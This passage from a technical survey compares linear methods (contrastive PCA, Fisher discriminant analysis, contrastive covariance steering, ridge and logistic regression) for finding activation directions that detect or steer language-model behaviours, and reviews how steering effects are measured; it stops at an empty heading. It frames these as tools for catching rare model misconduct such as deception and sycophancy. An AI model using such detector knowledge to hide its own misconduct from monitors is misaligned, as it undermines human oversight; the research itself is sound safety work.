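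Contrasting variances looks better when the behaviour is common but unlabelled. If activations scatter in the same way with and without the behaviour, then T = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ and B = Σ. At r = 1 the within-class covariance cancels, leaving only a multiple of δδᵀ, whose leading eigenvector points along the mean difference. In the running example, taking all eight activations as the target and the four negative ones as the background gives exactly v = (0.6, 0.8). The calculation doesn't use the target examples' labels, so a developer with a clean background and a mixed, unlabelled target could recover the same line as someone who had labelled everything.

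Contrastive PCA can also find a behaviour that leaves the mean activation unchanged but pushes different examples in opposite directions along a line. A detector could then flag any example whose projection onto that line is far above or below the usual value. It is less clear how to steer along the line, because neither end corresponds to more of the behaviour.

### Dividing by the background

Dividing the variances instead of subtracting them removes the need to choose r. Fukunaga and Koontz proposed a criterion of this kind in 1970, and researchers in neuroscience, cosmology and climate science use it under other names. Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues (2026), in *Who Moved My Z Boson?*, apply it to the gradients of a model that generates particle collisions. In the notation used here, the criterion is

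J(u) = uᵀTu / uᵀ(T + B)u

J is the target's share of the total variance along u, so it lies between 0 and 1. Ranking directions by J gives the same order as ranking them by the ratio of target to background variance. In the example, topic scores 10/20 = 0.5 and the behaviour scores 4/5 = 0.8, so the behaviour ranks higher without any tuning.

Maximising J gives Tu = λ(T + B)u, a generalised eigenproblem, with matrices on both sides. The Fukunaga–Koontz transform solves it in three steps:

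1. Rescale the space so that the total variance, T + B, is 1 in every direction. Statisticians call this whitening.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the rescaled target matrix. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ in the target has eigenvalue 1 − λ in the background, because the two matrices now add up to the identity.
3. Take the eigenvector with the largest λ and convert it back to the original coordinates.

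The sign is arbitrary here too. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues choose the one that makes the target class's average gradient point along the vector.

The subtractive form favours large absolute differences in variance, while the ratio favours large relative ones. Suppose a third axis has a variance of 0.1 in the target and 0.01 in the background. Its ratio score is 0.91, higher than the behaviour's 0.8, but at r = 1 its subtractive score is only 0.09, against 3 for the behaviour. The ratio is therefore better at finding a weak signal in a low-variance direction, but noise there can also distort it more easily.

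Small samples make this much worse. A background of 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions leaves more than 3,000 perpendicular directions along which the background sample does not vary. The target sample will almost certainly vary along some of them, which gives a perfect but meaningless score of J = 1. Before using the ratio, one has to restrict the search to fewer dimensions or add artificial variance to the matrix in the denominator. The subtractive form needs no inverse and always returns an answer, but that answer may be poor.

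Urquía-Calderón and colleagues also change the matrices, averaging squared projections without subtracting the class mean, so that each entry combines variance with squared mean. They want a direction that affects one class of collisions but not the others. They argue that large individual responses can cancel in a difference of means, and that a criterion that controls only the spread can let all the other examples shift together. Keeping the mean in the matrix penalises both. It also lets a consistent shift count as a signal, which ordinary contrastive PCA does not.

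### Contrasting pairs with their own members

Schouten and Bloem apply both forms to contrast pairs. Their target is the set of paired differences, and their background is the set of individual activations that make up the pairs. They centre the activations first. In the subtractive form, the score of a direction u is

Σᵢ (uᵀdᵢ)² − Σᵢ [(uᵀh₊ᵢ)² + (uᵀh₋ᵢ)²] = −2 Σᵢ (uᵀh₊ᵢ)(uᵀh₋ᵢ)

The squares cancel, leaving only the products of the two members' projections. If the members share a topic, their projections have the same sign and the score is negative. If a property varies independently in the two members, the products average to zero no matter how large its variance is. Only a property that puts the members on opposite sides of the average gives a positive score.

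This solves the earlier problem with PCA, where the unrelated property scored 32 and the behaviour scored 25. The unrelated property now scores 0, while the behaviour scores 12.5 per pair, with the two members at 2.5 and −2.5.

The improvement also appears in the real data. At the full stop, the leading direction's accuracy rises from 56% to 93% on comparisons, from 51% to 99% on city locations and from 53% to 93% on Amazon reviews. The ratio form scores 94%, 99% and 93% respectively. Both forms still fit the direction without labels.

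Schouten and Bloem developed these eigenproblems to explain contrast-consistent search, an earlier unsupervised method. It trains a probe to give a claim and its denial probabilities that add up to one, and a term in its loss also rewards confident answers. They found that this term pulls the probe towards directions of high variance. The result also depends on the random starting point. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% across 30 starts. The subtractive eigenproblem has a direct solution and gives 82% every time.

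The eigenvalues can help check a contrast set. If the members of each pair differ consistently in only one property, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for the Amazon reviews. The spectrum was flatter on the datasets where contrast-consistent search was unreliable, which suggests the pairs did not isolate a single property.

COPA is the most informative case. Each question gives an event and asks which of two possible causes or effects is more likely. Two eigenvalues stood out. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the largest projections on the first eigenvector and found that it tracked whether an answer was pleasant. For the event "The host served dinner to his guests", the answer in which the guests went hungry scored 3.2, and the one in which they were gracious scored −2.3. The first direction predicted the correct answer 53% of the time, close to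 chance, while the second reached 70%. A mean difference is a single vector, so it does not show in the same way that the pairs differ in more than one respect.

Researchers can also use the same method to separate several properties deliberately. Schouten and Bloem varied both the country and the presence of a negation in statements about cities. They found three perpendicular directions, which tracked whether the statement was true, whether it would be true without the negation, and whether it contained a negation.

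However, a large gap between eigenvalues only shows that one property dominates. That property might be the wrong one, and identifying it requires labels or a close look at examples. Schouten and Bloem also hoped to separate the best direction for classifying from the best direction for moving an activation from one class to the other, but both of their formulations force the two directions to be the same. Their experiments test classification, not whether adding these vectors would change what the model does.

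### Contrastive covariance steering

Xenos and colleagues return to the mean difference but use contrasting variances to filter it. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, outperformed the other steering methods in their own comparisons. It uses several classes of examples, one for the target behaviour and the others for concepts whose variation should be ignored, which they call nuisance classes. The steps are:

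1. For each prompt, average the activations over all tokens at one layer. Compute the mean μ_c of each class c.
2. Average the class means to obtain the grand mean μ_G. Every class counts equally, whatever its size.
3. Compute each class's displacement from the grand mean, δ_c = μ_c − μ_G.
4. Compute each class's scatter around the grand mean, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ, where Σ_c is the covariance within the class.
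5. For the target t, compute A_t = S_t − r × (the average scatter of the nuisance classes).
6. Take the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. Let P be the matrix that projects any vector onto the space they span.
7. Project the target's displacement onto this space to get the steering vector, v = Pδ_t.

During generation, they scale v to length one and add it to the activation at every token, with a steering strength proportional to that activation's length.

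Step 4 keeps the mean shift that contrastive PCA discards. Step 7 determines the sign of v, because projecting a vector onto a subspace never reverses it. The projection also connects the method to its alternatives. If k = d, it changes nothing, and v is the displacement from the grand mean. If k = 1, v lies along the leading eigenvector, and the displacement determines only its sign and length.

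A small example shows when the filter works. Let the axes again be topic and behaviour, with within-class variances of 10 and 1 in all three classes. The target's displacement is (3, 2), so the contrast set is badly confounded by topic. The two nuisance classes each have a displacement of (−1.5, −1). Then S_t has rows (19, 6) and (6, 5), and the average nuisance scatter has rows (12.25, 1.5) and (1.5, 2). With k = 1, the angle between the steering vector and the behaviour axis depends on r as follows.

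| Weight r | Angle to the behaviour axis |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70° |
| 1 | 56° |
| 2 | 21° |
| 2.5 | 11° |

The unfiltered displacement is also 56 degrees from the behaviour axis, so the filter has no effect at r = 1. All three classes have the same within-class covariance, which cancels at that weight and leaves a multiple of δ_tδ_tᵀ, where δ_t still includes topic. The filter removes topic only if the weight is larger or topic varies less in the target class than in the nuisance classes. For instance, if the target examples were nearly all about one subject, with a topic variance of 1 instead of 10, the angle at r = 1 would fall to 30 degrees.

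The number of nuisance classes also matters. With only one, the two classes' displacements are equal and opposite, so δδᵀ is the same for both. At r = 1 these terms cancel and A_t is the matrix from ordinary contrastive PCA. At higher weights the method penalises the direction of the mean difference. With m classes whose means are all equally far apart, each nuisance class's squared displacement along δ_t is 1/(m − 1)² of the target's, or a quarter for three classes and a hundredth for eleven. This may partly explain why Xenos and colleagues saw a marked improvement when they added five to ten other concepts to a single negative class.

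Adding more nuisance classes can make results worse, because the filter cannot separate confounds from components that related behaviours share. If the nuisance classes for deception included flattery, for example, the method might remove a shared component needed for steering. Xenos and colleagues found slightly worse results with 50 nuisance concepts than with 20, and mention correlated concepts as a risk of large pools.

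The best settings also vary. For steering towards agreeableness, cross-validation selected k = 2 and r = 0.3 in Llama, k = 1 and r = 1 in Qwen, and k = 32 and r = 0 in Gemma. A weight of r = 0 means no contrast, so the best filter for this trait in Gemma used only the target's own scatter. Choosing these values requires generating text under many settings and scoring it for the behaviour.

Xenos and colleagues acknowledge that the scatter matrices can become ill-conditioned when data are very scarce. Some eigenvalues are then tiny compared with others, and small changes in the sample can alter the result substantially. A developer could estimate the nuisance scatter from plentiful ordinary data, but this would not improve the estimate of the target scatter. Three examples of misconduct give a target scatter with at most three directions of non-zero variance. Subtracting the nuisance scatter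 cannot add directions with positive scores, so at most three remain, and they depend heavily on which three cases the developer caught.

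## The case for discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis adjusts the difference between the class means for the scatter within the classes. Under certain assumptions, the resulting detector is provably optimal. The case for using the same direction to steer the network is weaker.

### Fisher's criterion

The method comes from botany. Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, looked for the weighted sum of four flower measurements that best told species of iris apart. He wanted the averages of two species to be as far apart as possible, relative to the spread within each species. For a direction w in activation space, with δ the difference of means and Σ the within-class covariance, this means maximising

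J(w) = (wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator of J is the squared gap between the class means along w, and the denominator is the variance within the classes. The square root of J is d-prime, the gap measured in within-class standard deviations. Doubling the length of w multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by four, so J depends only on the direction of w.

At the maximum the gradient of J is zero, which gives

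(wᵀΣw) δ = (wᵀδ) Σw

Both brackets are just numbers, so Σw must be parallel to δ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives the solution:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

Its d-prime is √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance between the two means.

In the running example, the inverse of Σ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). Multiplying it by δ = (3, 4) gives the direction (−1, 5). The last column of the table gives the distance between the lowest positive projection and the highest negative one.

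| Direction | d-prime | Gap between the closest examples |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, (3, 4) | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Second axis, (0, 1) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Discriminant, (−1, 5) | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The positive examples average 3 units higher on the first coordinate, but the discriminant gives that coordinate a negative weight because the two coordinates rise and fall together within each class. Some of the second coordinate's variation within a class is therefore shared with the first, and subtracting a little of the first coordinate removes some of that shared variation.

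### Discounting noisy directions

The two methods can also give different directions when the coordinates are uncorrelated but have unequal variances. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have within-class variances of 9 and 1, and the mean difference δ is (1, 1). Then Σ⁻¹δ = (1/9, 1), which is about 39 degrees away from the mean difference.

D-prime is 0.63 along the mean difference and 1.05 along the discriminant. If the activations are normally distributed, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (the AUROC) rises from 0.67 to 0.77.

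Both coordinates contribute the same gap, but the first adds nine times as much variance. Ignoring the first coordinate would give a d-prime of 1.0. The discriminant does slightly better by giving it a small weight, because even a noisy coordinate carries some information.

This correction only reduces noise from properties that vary within the classes. Suppose the first coordinate tracks response length. If both classes contain short and long responses, the variance within each class is large, and discriminant analysis reduces the weight on length. But if every positive response is long and every negative one is short, length hardly varies within either class, and the method will give it a large weight even though it is a confound.

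### The best detector, if the covariance is right

The strongest claim for the method assumes that activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at h is then

log(p₊(h) / p₋(h)) = δᵀΣ⁻¹h + constant

The terms quadratic in h cancel because both classes have the same Σ. Setting a threshold on this ratio catches the largest possible share of positive examples at any given rate of false alarms. Therefore no other score, linear or nonlinear, has a higher AUROC, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out. Even a large neural network trained on unlimited examples could at best match the discriminant.

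If the covariances differ, the quadratic terms remain and the best detector is no longer a single direction. If a behaviour changes only the scatter, δ is zero and discriminant analysis finds no direction, though contrastive PCA can handle this case.

The main objection to discriminant analysis is that Σ has to be estimated. With fewer examples than dimensions, the estimate has no inverse, so researchers use shrinkage or another form of regularisation. Even when the inverse exists, it magnifies errors in the smallest variances. If a coordinate has a true variance of 1 but a sample variance of 0.1, it gets ten times the weight it should. The difference of means avoids this error because it doesn't use Σ.

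Supporters reasonably argue that discriminant analysis can work even when misconduct is rare. If the two classes share a covariance, a developer can estimate it almost entirely from ordinary transcripts, of which there may be hundreds of thousands, and needs the three verified cases only to estimate the positive mean. Contrastive covariance steering, by comparison, requires an estimate of the target class's own covariance. However, the argument holds only if misconduct has the same covariance as ordinary behaviour, and three cases are too few to check this.

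A better covariance estimate also cannot make up for a contrast set whose classes barely differ. In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, Fisher (1938) distinguishes the distance between two groups from the direction in which one lies from the other. He notes that neither can be significantly estimated if the available measurements do not distinguish the groups.

### Regression finds the same direction

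Fisher also showed that ordinary least-squares regression gives the discriminant. One codes the labels as n₋/n for positive examples and −n₊/n for negative ones, so that they average zero, and predicts them from the activations. The regression weights b satisfy

(nΣ + cδδᵀ) b = cδ, where c = n₊n₋/n

Moving the second term to the right gives nΣb = c(1 − δᵀb)δ. Since c(1 − δᵀb) is a scalar, b is parallel to Σ⁻¹δ. In the running example, b is (−1, 5)/21.

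Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared length of b. This adds a multiple of the identity matrix I to the matrix on the left, and the solution becomes

b ∝ (Σ + kI)⁻¹δ

where k is the penalty divided by n. The effect is the same as adding a variance of k in every direction. As k grows, the differences between the original variances matter less, and the solution turns towards the mean difference. The example with variances 9 and 1 shows the whole range:

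| Added variance k | Direction | Angle to the mean difference | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.11, 1) | 39° | 1.05 |
| 1 | (0.20, 1) | 34° | 1.03 |
| 5 | (0.43, 1) | 22° | 0.88 |
| 50 | (0.86, 1) | 4° | 0.67 |
| unlimited | (1, 1) | 0° | 0.63 |

Any penalty lowers d-prime here because the calculation uses the true covariance. With an estimated covariance, some penalty may help. The table also shows that a researcher can choose any point between the two methods.

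Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?*, use a ridge classifier to detect AI-generated images. They describe its weights as proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which is strictly true only without the penalty. When a new labelled example arrives, a small correction to the stored inverse gives exactly the same weights as refitting on all the data. This would also work for language models, so a developer who verifies cases of misconduct one at a time could update a detector after each case with little computation.

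Logistic regression models the log odds of the positive class as a linear function of h. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the true log odds are δᵀΣ⁻¹h plus a constant, so with unlimited data logistic regression finds the same direction as discriminant analysis.

Logistic regression and discriminant analysis can give different results on real data, and if the classes are not normally distributed, they may disagree even with unlimited data. Logistic regression gives little weight to examples that it already classifies with confidence, whereas discriminant analysis gives every example equal weight when estimating the means and the covariance.

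A small sample causes a bigger departure. Once some direction separates the classes perfectly, scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so without a penalty they grow without limit. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, the one with the widest gap between the closest members of the two classes. In the running example this is the second axis, (0, 1), with a gap of 2.0. The maximum-margin direction depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary, so a single unusual example can change it.

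A strong penalty, by contrast, keeps logistic regression close to the mean difference. Stopping training early does too, because the first step points along the mean difference when the classes are balanced, as Im and Li showed. Comparisons between logistic regression and the mean difference are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the penalty, the length of training and the number of examples.

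### How far apart the two directions can be

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) proves a lemma about the angle between δ and Σ⁻¹δ when Σ is invertible.

The directions δ and Σ⁻¹δ coincide exactly when the mean difference δ is an eigenvector of Σ. If Σδ = λδ, then Σ⁻¹δ = δ/λ, which points the same way as δ. Conversely, if δ = cΣ⁻¹δ, then multiplying both sides by Σ gives Σδ = cδ. If the variance is equal in every direction, every vector is an eigenvector. Otherwise, the mean difference has to line up with one of the axes of the scatter. Bodin and colleagues had to make a similar assumption about the boundary between the classes.

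The second part gives a lower bound on the cosine:

cos(δ, Σ⁻¹δ) ≥ 1/κ

Here κ is the condition number of Σ, the ratio of the largest variance in any direction to the smallest. The cosine is positive, so the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart.

In the example with variances 9 and 1, κ is 9 and the bound is 0.11, while the actual cosine is 0.78. The Kantorovich inequality gives a tighter bound of 2√κ/(κ + 1), which is 0.6 here, corresponding to an angle of 53 degrees. A mean difference of (3, 1) would give a cosine of exactly 0.6.

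Pham and colleagues use the lemma to argue that the two directions are strongly correlated as long as the scatter is not too uneven, especially after regularisation. That is fair for small condition numbers, but if the largest variance is 10,000 times the smallest, even the tighter bound on the cosine is only 0.02, which allows an angle of 89 degrees. The angles in real models are large too. At the discriminant end of their range, Sadeghi and Becker found cosines with the mean difference of only 0.25 to 0.46 (angles of about 63 to 76 degrees), even though they had regularised the covariance. The two methods should therefore not be treated as interchangeable for detection or steering in practice.

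### Filters and patterns

The angle matters most when a researcher wants to steer with a direction found for detection. In the example with variances 9 and 1, if the negative mean is at (0, 0) and the positive mean is at (1, 1), adding the mean difference moves the negative mean exactly onto the positive one. A step of the same length, 1.41, along the discriminant ends at (0.16, 1.41), which is too far along the second coordinate and much too short along the first. That point is 0.94 from the positive mean, so the step closes only about a third of the distance.

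A shorter step does not solve the problem. A step of length 1.10 ends at (0.12, 1.10), which is 0.88 away from the positive mean even though the detector gives both points the same discriminant score. Later layers of the network might still respond differently to the two points.

Whitening the activations, this time by their within-class covariance, helps to explain why. In the example, this means dividing the first coordinate by 3, which gives it a variance of 1. The mean difference becomes (1/3, 1), which is also the discriminant because the scatter is now equal in all directions.

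The disagreement returns with the conversion to the original coordinates, because a shift and a detector convert differently:

- **As a shift.** Adding 1/3 to the rescaled first coordinate is the same as adding 1 to the original one. The vector becomes (1, 1), the mean difference.
- **As a detector.** The rescaled first coordinate is the original divided by 3, and its weight is 1/3. The weight on the original coordinate is therefore 1/9, and the vector becomes (1/9, 1), the discriminant.

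Sadeghi and Becker apply the same rule when they transfer directions from one language model to another. They fit one linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and a separate map back. They transfer steering vectors with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, because a probe has to score the same input similarly in both models.

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter, which extracts a signal from measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. If s is the signal, a is its pattern and w is the filter, then

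h = a·s + noise, and the estimate of s is wᵀh

Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The pattern is (1, 0), because the brain signal appears only in the first channel. Adding (1, −1) to the measurements to imitate the brain signal would also change the heartbeat reading.

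The weights can be even more misleading. In another of their examples, two classes differ by 3 in the first channel and not at all in the second. Because the channels are correlated, the discriminant is (1, 2), which puts twice as much weight on the channel that contains no information about the class by itself. From the means and covariance they give, this weighting improves detection, raising d-prime from 3.0 for the first channel alone to 4.6. But a step along (1, 2) would mostly change the second channel, where the classes don't differ.

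Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon has to know where a brain function originates before cutting, whereas a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate only has to decode the signal accurately. Steering is closer to the surgeon's task because it also intervenes on the system.

They also give a way to turn a filter into a pattern, which is to multiply it by the covariance of all the data, ignoring the class labels. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* applies this to discriminant weights to find out which areas of the cortex contributed to decoding speech. For activations, the overall covariance is Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, where p is the share of positive examples. Applied to the discriminant, the conversion gives

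(Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ) Σ⁻¹δ = (1 + p(1 − p)δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) δ

The bracket on the right is a number, so the discriminant's pattern is the mean difference up to scale. A supporter of discriminant analysis can therefore accept the difference of means for steering and still prefer the discriminant for detection.

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) derives the discriminant Σ⁻¹δ from Fisher's criterion and uses it as a "purified" steering vector for a model's reasoning. One argument for this is that if later layers respond to βᵀh, a unit step has the largest effect along β. Training may have made these layers detect the behaviour as accurately as possible, which would make β close to Σ⁻¹δ. In the example, with β = (1/9, 1), a unit step along the discriminant changes the response by 1.01, compared with 0.79 along the mean difference.

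But if later layers respond only to the first coordinate, with β = (1, 0), the same step along the discriminant changes the response by just 0.11, compared with 0.71 along the mean difference. Leaving out most of the class difference on that coordinate makes the steering cleaner if the difference is an accident of topic, but incomplete if it is part of how the model represents the behaviour. The means and covariance are the same in both cases, so only an intervention on the model can distinguish them. When Sadeghi and Becker intervened on three models, the directions that steered best were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

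## How control along a direction is measured

Whether one direction steers better than another depends on how a researcher measures behaviour, how far they push the activations and how much damage they tolerate. Published studies differ on all three, so a direction can look effective in one study and useless in another.

### Answer probabilities and logits

The cheapest test uses questions with two answers, one of which matches the behaviour. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference for a question is

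m = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

If we consider only these two answers, the matching one has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is 0.5 when m = 0. The table gives m for four invented questions at three steering strengths.

| Question | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
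| Mean | −1.25 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.375 |

Steering at α = 1 raises the mean logit difference from 0.75 to 1.5 and the mean probability from 0.66 to 0.74. Which question changed most depends on the measure. Question 2 gains more than question 1 in logits (3 versus 2) but less in probability (0.25 versus 0.46), because its probability started closer to 1.

Panickssery and colleagues reported probabilities. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues preferred the logit difference because it is probably closer to a linear function of the activations. Its drawback is that it gives equal weight to changes that don't affect the answer. A rise from −6 to −4 counts as much as a rise from −1 to 1, even though it leaves the probability below 2%.

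Both measures compare only two tokens, so m can go up even if steering makes a meaningless third token the most likely output. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, therefore discard any steering strength that makes invalid answers more common than they are without steering. They also discard a strength if over 80% of responses are the same option, since a model that answers "A" to everything is not showing the behaviour.

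### Steerability and backfiring inputs

To summarise the response to steering, Tan and colleagues computed the mean logit difference at seven steering strengths α from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line by least squares. The slope of this line is the steerability. For the data in the table, it is 1.375 logits per unit of α.

A straight line can hide a vector's effect. In Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy test, both signs of the vector lowered the score, so the line is almost flat and would wrongly suggest that the vector did nothing.

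The mean also hides inputs that respond in the wrong direction, so Tan and colleagues fitted a slope to each input and counted the negative ones. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues instead counted inputs whose logit difference fell when they added the vector once, in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). In the table, only question 3 backfires by the first definition, but questions 3 and 4 both backfire by the second. Question 4 has a positive slope only because subtracting the vector lowers m so much. The second definition is more relevant to someone who intends to add the vector.

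On 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun and colleagues found that steering backfired on about a third of all inputs, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Tan and colleagues, who used mean-difference vectors in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, had already found shares of nearly half on several of their 40 datasets. Where steering worked well, the slopes of individual inputs usually clustered around one value. They often formed two clusters (sometimes with one below zero) where it worked badly, in which case the average slope described neither group.

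Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the contrast sets by answer letter, and by "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. The models were still easier to steer towards the matching answer when it had a particular letter or word. The easier letter was B for accepting correction and A for a dataset about self-awareness. Such biases explained much of the variance between inputs on some datasets and little on others. Correcting for a model's usual preference for one letter would not remove these biases, because they affect how much steering changes the answer.

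They then added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, to see whether a vector computed from plain prompts would still work. Behaviours that were easy to steer with plain prompts tended to stay easy to steer, but the average effect was smaller, especially in Qwen. Steerability also correlated between the two models, so it seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model. To measure transfer, they divided the slope of the plain-prompt vector in the new setting by the slope of a vector computed in that setting. This ratio becomes unstable when the behaviour is hard to steer in the new setting, because the denominator is close to zero.

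Transfer worked better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. Braun's blunter summary is that vectors generalise best when the model already expresses the target behaviour. This is a problem for safety work, which often uses steering to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

### Monotonicity

Steering is easier to use if increasing the strength always produces more of the behaviour. Torop and colleagues measure this with the Spearman correlation between the strength α and the mean score. This is the correlation between the ranks of the strengths and the ranks of the scores, so it equals 1 if every increase in α raises the score and −1 if every increase lowers it.

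Monotonicity uses only ranks, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect. Scores that rise from 0.500 to 0.501 to 0.502 give a perfect 1. Torop and colleagues therefore also report an effect size, which is the highest mean score at any strength α ≥ 0 minus the lowest mean score at any α ≤ 0. Both ranges include α = 0, so the effect size is never negative, even for a vector that works in reverse.

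Effect size and rank correlation can be misleading even when reported together. Suppose the score is 0.4 at α = −1, 0.6 without steering and 0.5 at α = 1. The effect size is 0.2 and the rank correlation is 0.5, the minimum that Torop and colleagues required of a normally working vector. But adding the vector made the behaviour less common than it was without steering. Testing more strengths makes this less likely (Torop and colleagues tried over 40), but publishing the whole curve with the unsteered score marked is safer.

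### Ratings of generated text

Most uses of steering involve whole responses, and researchers usually ask another language model to rate them. Meaningless text contains no flattery, so a vector that ruins the output could appear to reduce sycophancy very effectively. Torop and colleagues prevent this by giving degraded responses the worst possible score, which is the lowest when promoting a behaviour and the highest when suppressing it. They also reject any steering strength that degrades more than 5% of responses.

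Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, build the penalty into the score itself. Their benchmark covers 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. A judge gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it incorporates the concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

A rating of 0 makes the score 0. The table compares the rule with the ordinary mean. The judge would never give a single rating of 0.5, but that row helps show how quickly the penalty grows.

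| Ratings | Harmonic mean | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 2, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The harmonic mean is 0 for fluent, relevant answers that ignore the concept, which an unsteered model produces anyway. An ordinary mean would score them as high as 1.33. Applying the harmonic mean to each response separately also matters. If half of the responses had ratings of 2, 2 and 0 and the other half 0, 2 and 2, every response would score 0, but averaging the ratings first would give 1, 2 and 1, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. The final score doesn't show which rating was low, so the three components are worth reporting too.

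*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) averages two ratings out of 100, one for the concept and one for coherence. A perfectly coherent answer with no trace of the concept therefore scores 50. The paper's best result for making Gemma 2 2B "evil" was 55.3, which is close to what a model could get without any steering, even though it looks like moderate success.

Judges also differ in how high their ratings are. Robertson and colleagues had three models rate the same 88,000 responses for the strength of the concept, and the average ratings were 59, 48 and 40. The judges largely agreed on which settings worked better, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94, but the same setting came out best under all three for only 9 of the 20 concepts. Scores from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable, even when the studies use the same scale.

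### Making strengths comparable

Tan and colleagues add the mean difference at its full length, so a behaviour with a longer mean difference gets a larger push at the same multiplier. For example, a vector with a length of 5 and a slope of 2 logits has higher steerability than one with a length of 2 and a slope of 1 logit, but its effect per unit of length is smaller (0.4 logits versus 0.5).

Wu and colleagues scale nearly all their directions to length one. They then set the strength to a chosen factor times the largest projection on that direction in their evaluation data. A factor of 1 thus adds roughly as much of the direction as the strongest natural example contains.

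The size of the activations also matters because it varies between layers and models. A vector of length 5 is a 10% change to an activation of length 50 but a 25% change to one of length 20. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the activations at that layer. Contrastive covariance steering similarly scales its vector to each activation. Researchers should also state which tokens they steer. Tan and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues steered every token after the prompt.

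Even pushes of equal relative length can disrupt the model to very different degrees, because later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. Comparing methods at one fixed strength favours whichever works well at that strength. A fairer comparison varies the strength and measures how much of the behaviour each method achieves for the same loss in quality. When Wu and colleagues did this, higher strengths made responses less relevant to the instruction for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept rating rose at first and then fell, so the strongest settings scored worse than moderate ones on both the concept and relevance.

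### Choosing the layer and strength

Trying many settings and reporting the best score exaggerates the effect, because that score is partly due to luck. If 14 strengths were equally good and their measured scores had independent, normally distributed errors, the best score would on average be about 1.7 standard errors too high. With 50 strengths, it would be about 2.2 standard errors too high.

The remedy is to choose the strength or layer on one set of inputs and measure control on another. For each concept, Wu and colleagues generate responses to ten instructions at 14 strengths, pick the best strength on five of the instructions and score it on the other five. This removes the bias, but a choice based on only five instructions is noisy. Tan and colleagues reserve 10% of each dataset for choosing the layer and 50% for the final test.

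Too little searching can be equally misleading. Robertson and colleagues argue that many apparent failures of steering with a single direction are failures to find the right layer and strength. For 20 concepts in three models, they searched across every layer and nine strengths, using an optimiser that chose what to try next from earlier results. Each search had 50 trials, and each trial required generating and rating 100 responses. One search would take almost four hours at the speeds reported for the Gemma models, and the whole project used about 4,000 GPU-hours.

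They shortened the search by first examining the contrast set. At the last token of the prompt, they measured how closely the directions of the paired differences agreed, and restricted the search to the 15 layers where they agreed most. This cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2. The best score barely changed on average, but the restriction clearly lowered it in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Searches tended to take longer for concepts whose direction varied from question to question, although the correlation was only 0.44.

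The 95% target is less demanding than it sounds. For "evil" in Gemma 2 2B, 95% of the best score is 52.5, only 2.5 points above the score for a coherent answer with no evil in it. A researcher learns the best score only at the end of the search, so they can't use the trial count to decide when to stop. The 100 test questions were not used to compute the vectors, but the optimiser used them to choose its settings, so the best scores may be slightly too high.

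Findings differ on whether each behaviour needs its own layer. Tan and colleagues found the best layer so consistent across datasets that they fixed one per model. Robertson and colleagues found best layers ranging from 5 to 45 in Llama 3.3 70B. The difference may come from the task, since the first group measured a single answer token and the second rated whole responses.

Both approaches need spare examples. If a developer uses all three verified cases of misconduct to build the vector, none remain for choosing the settings. The developer can still use ordinary prompts to check whether steering damages the output, but not whether it reduces the misconduct.

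### The behaviour-capability frontier

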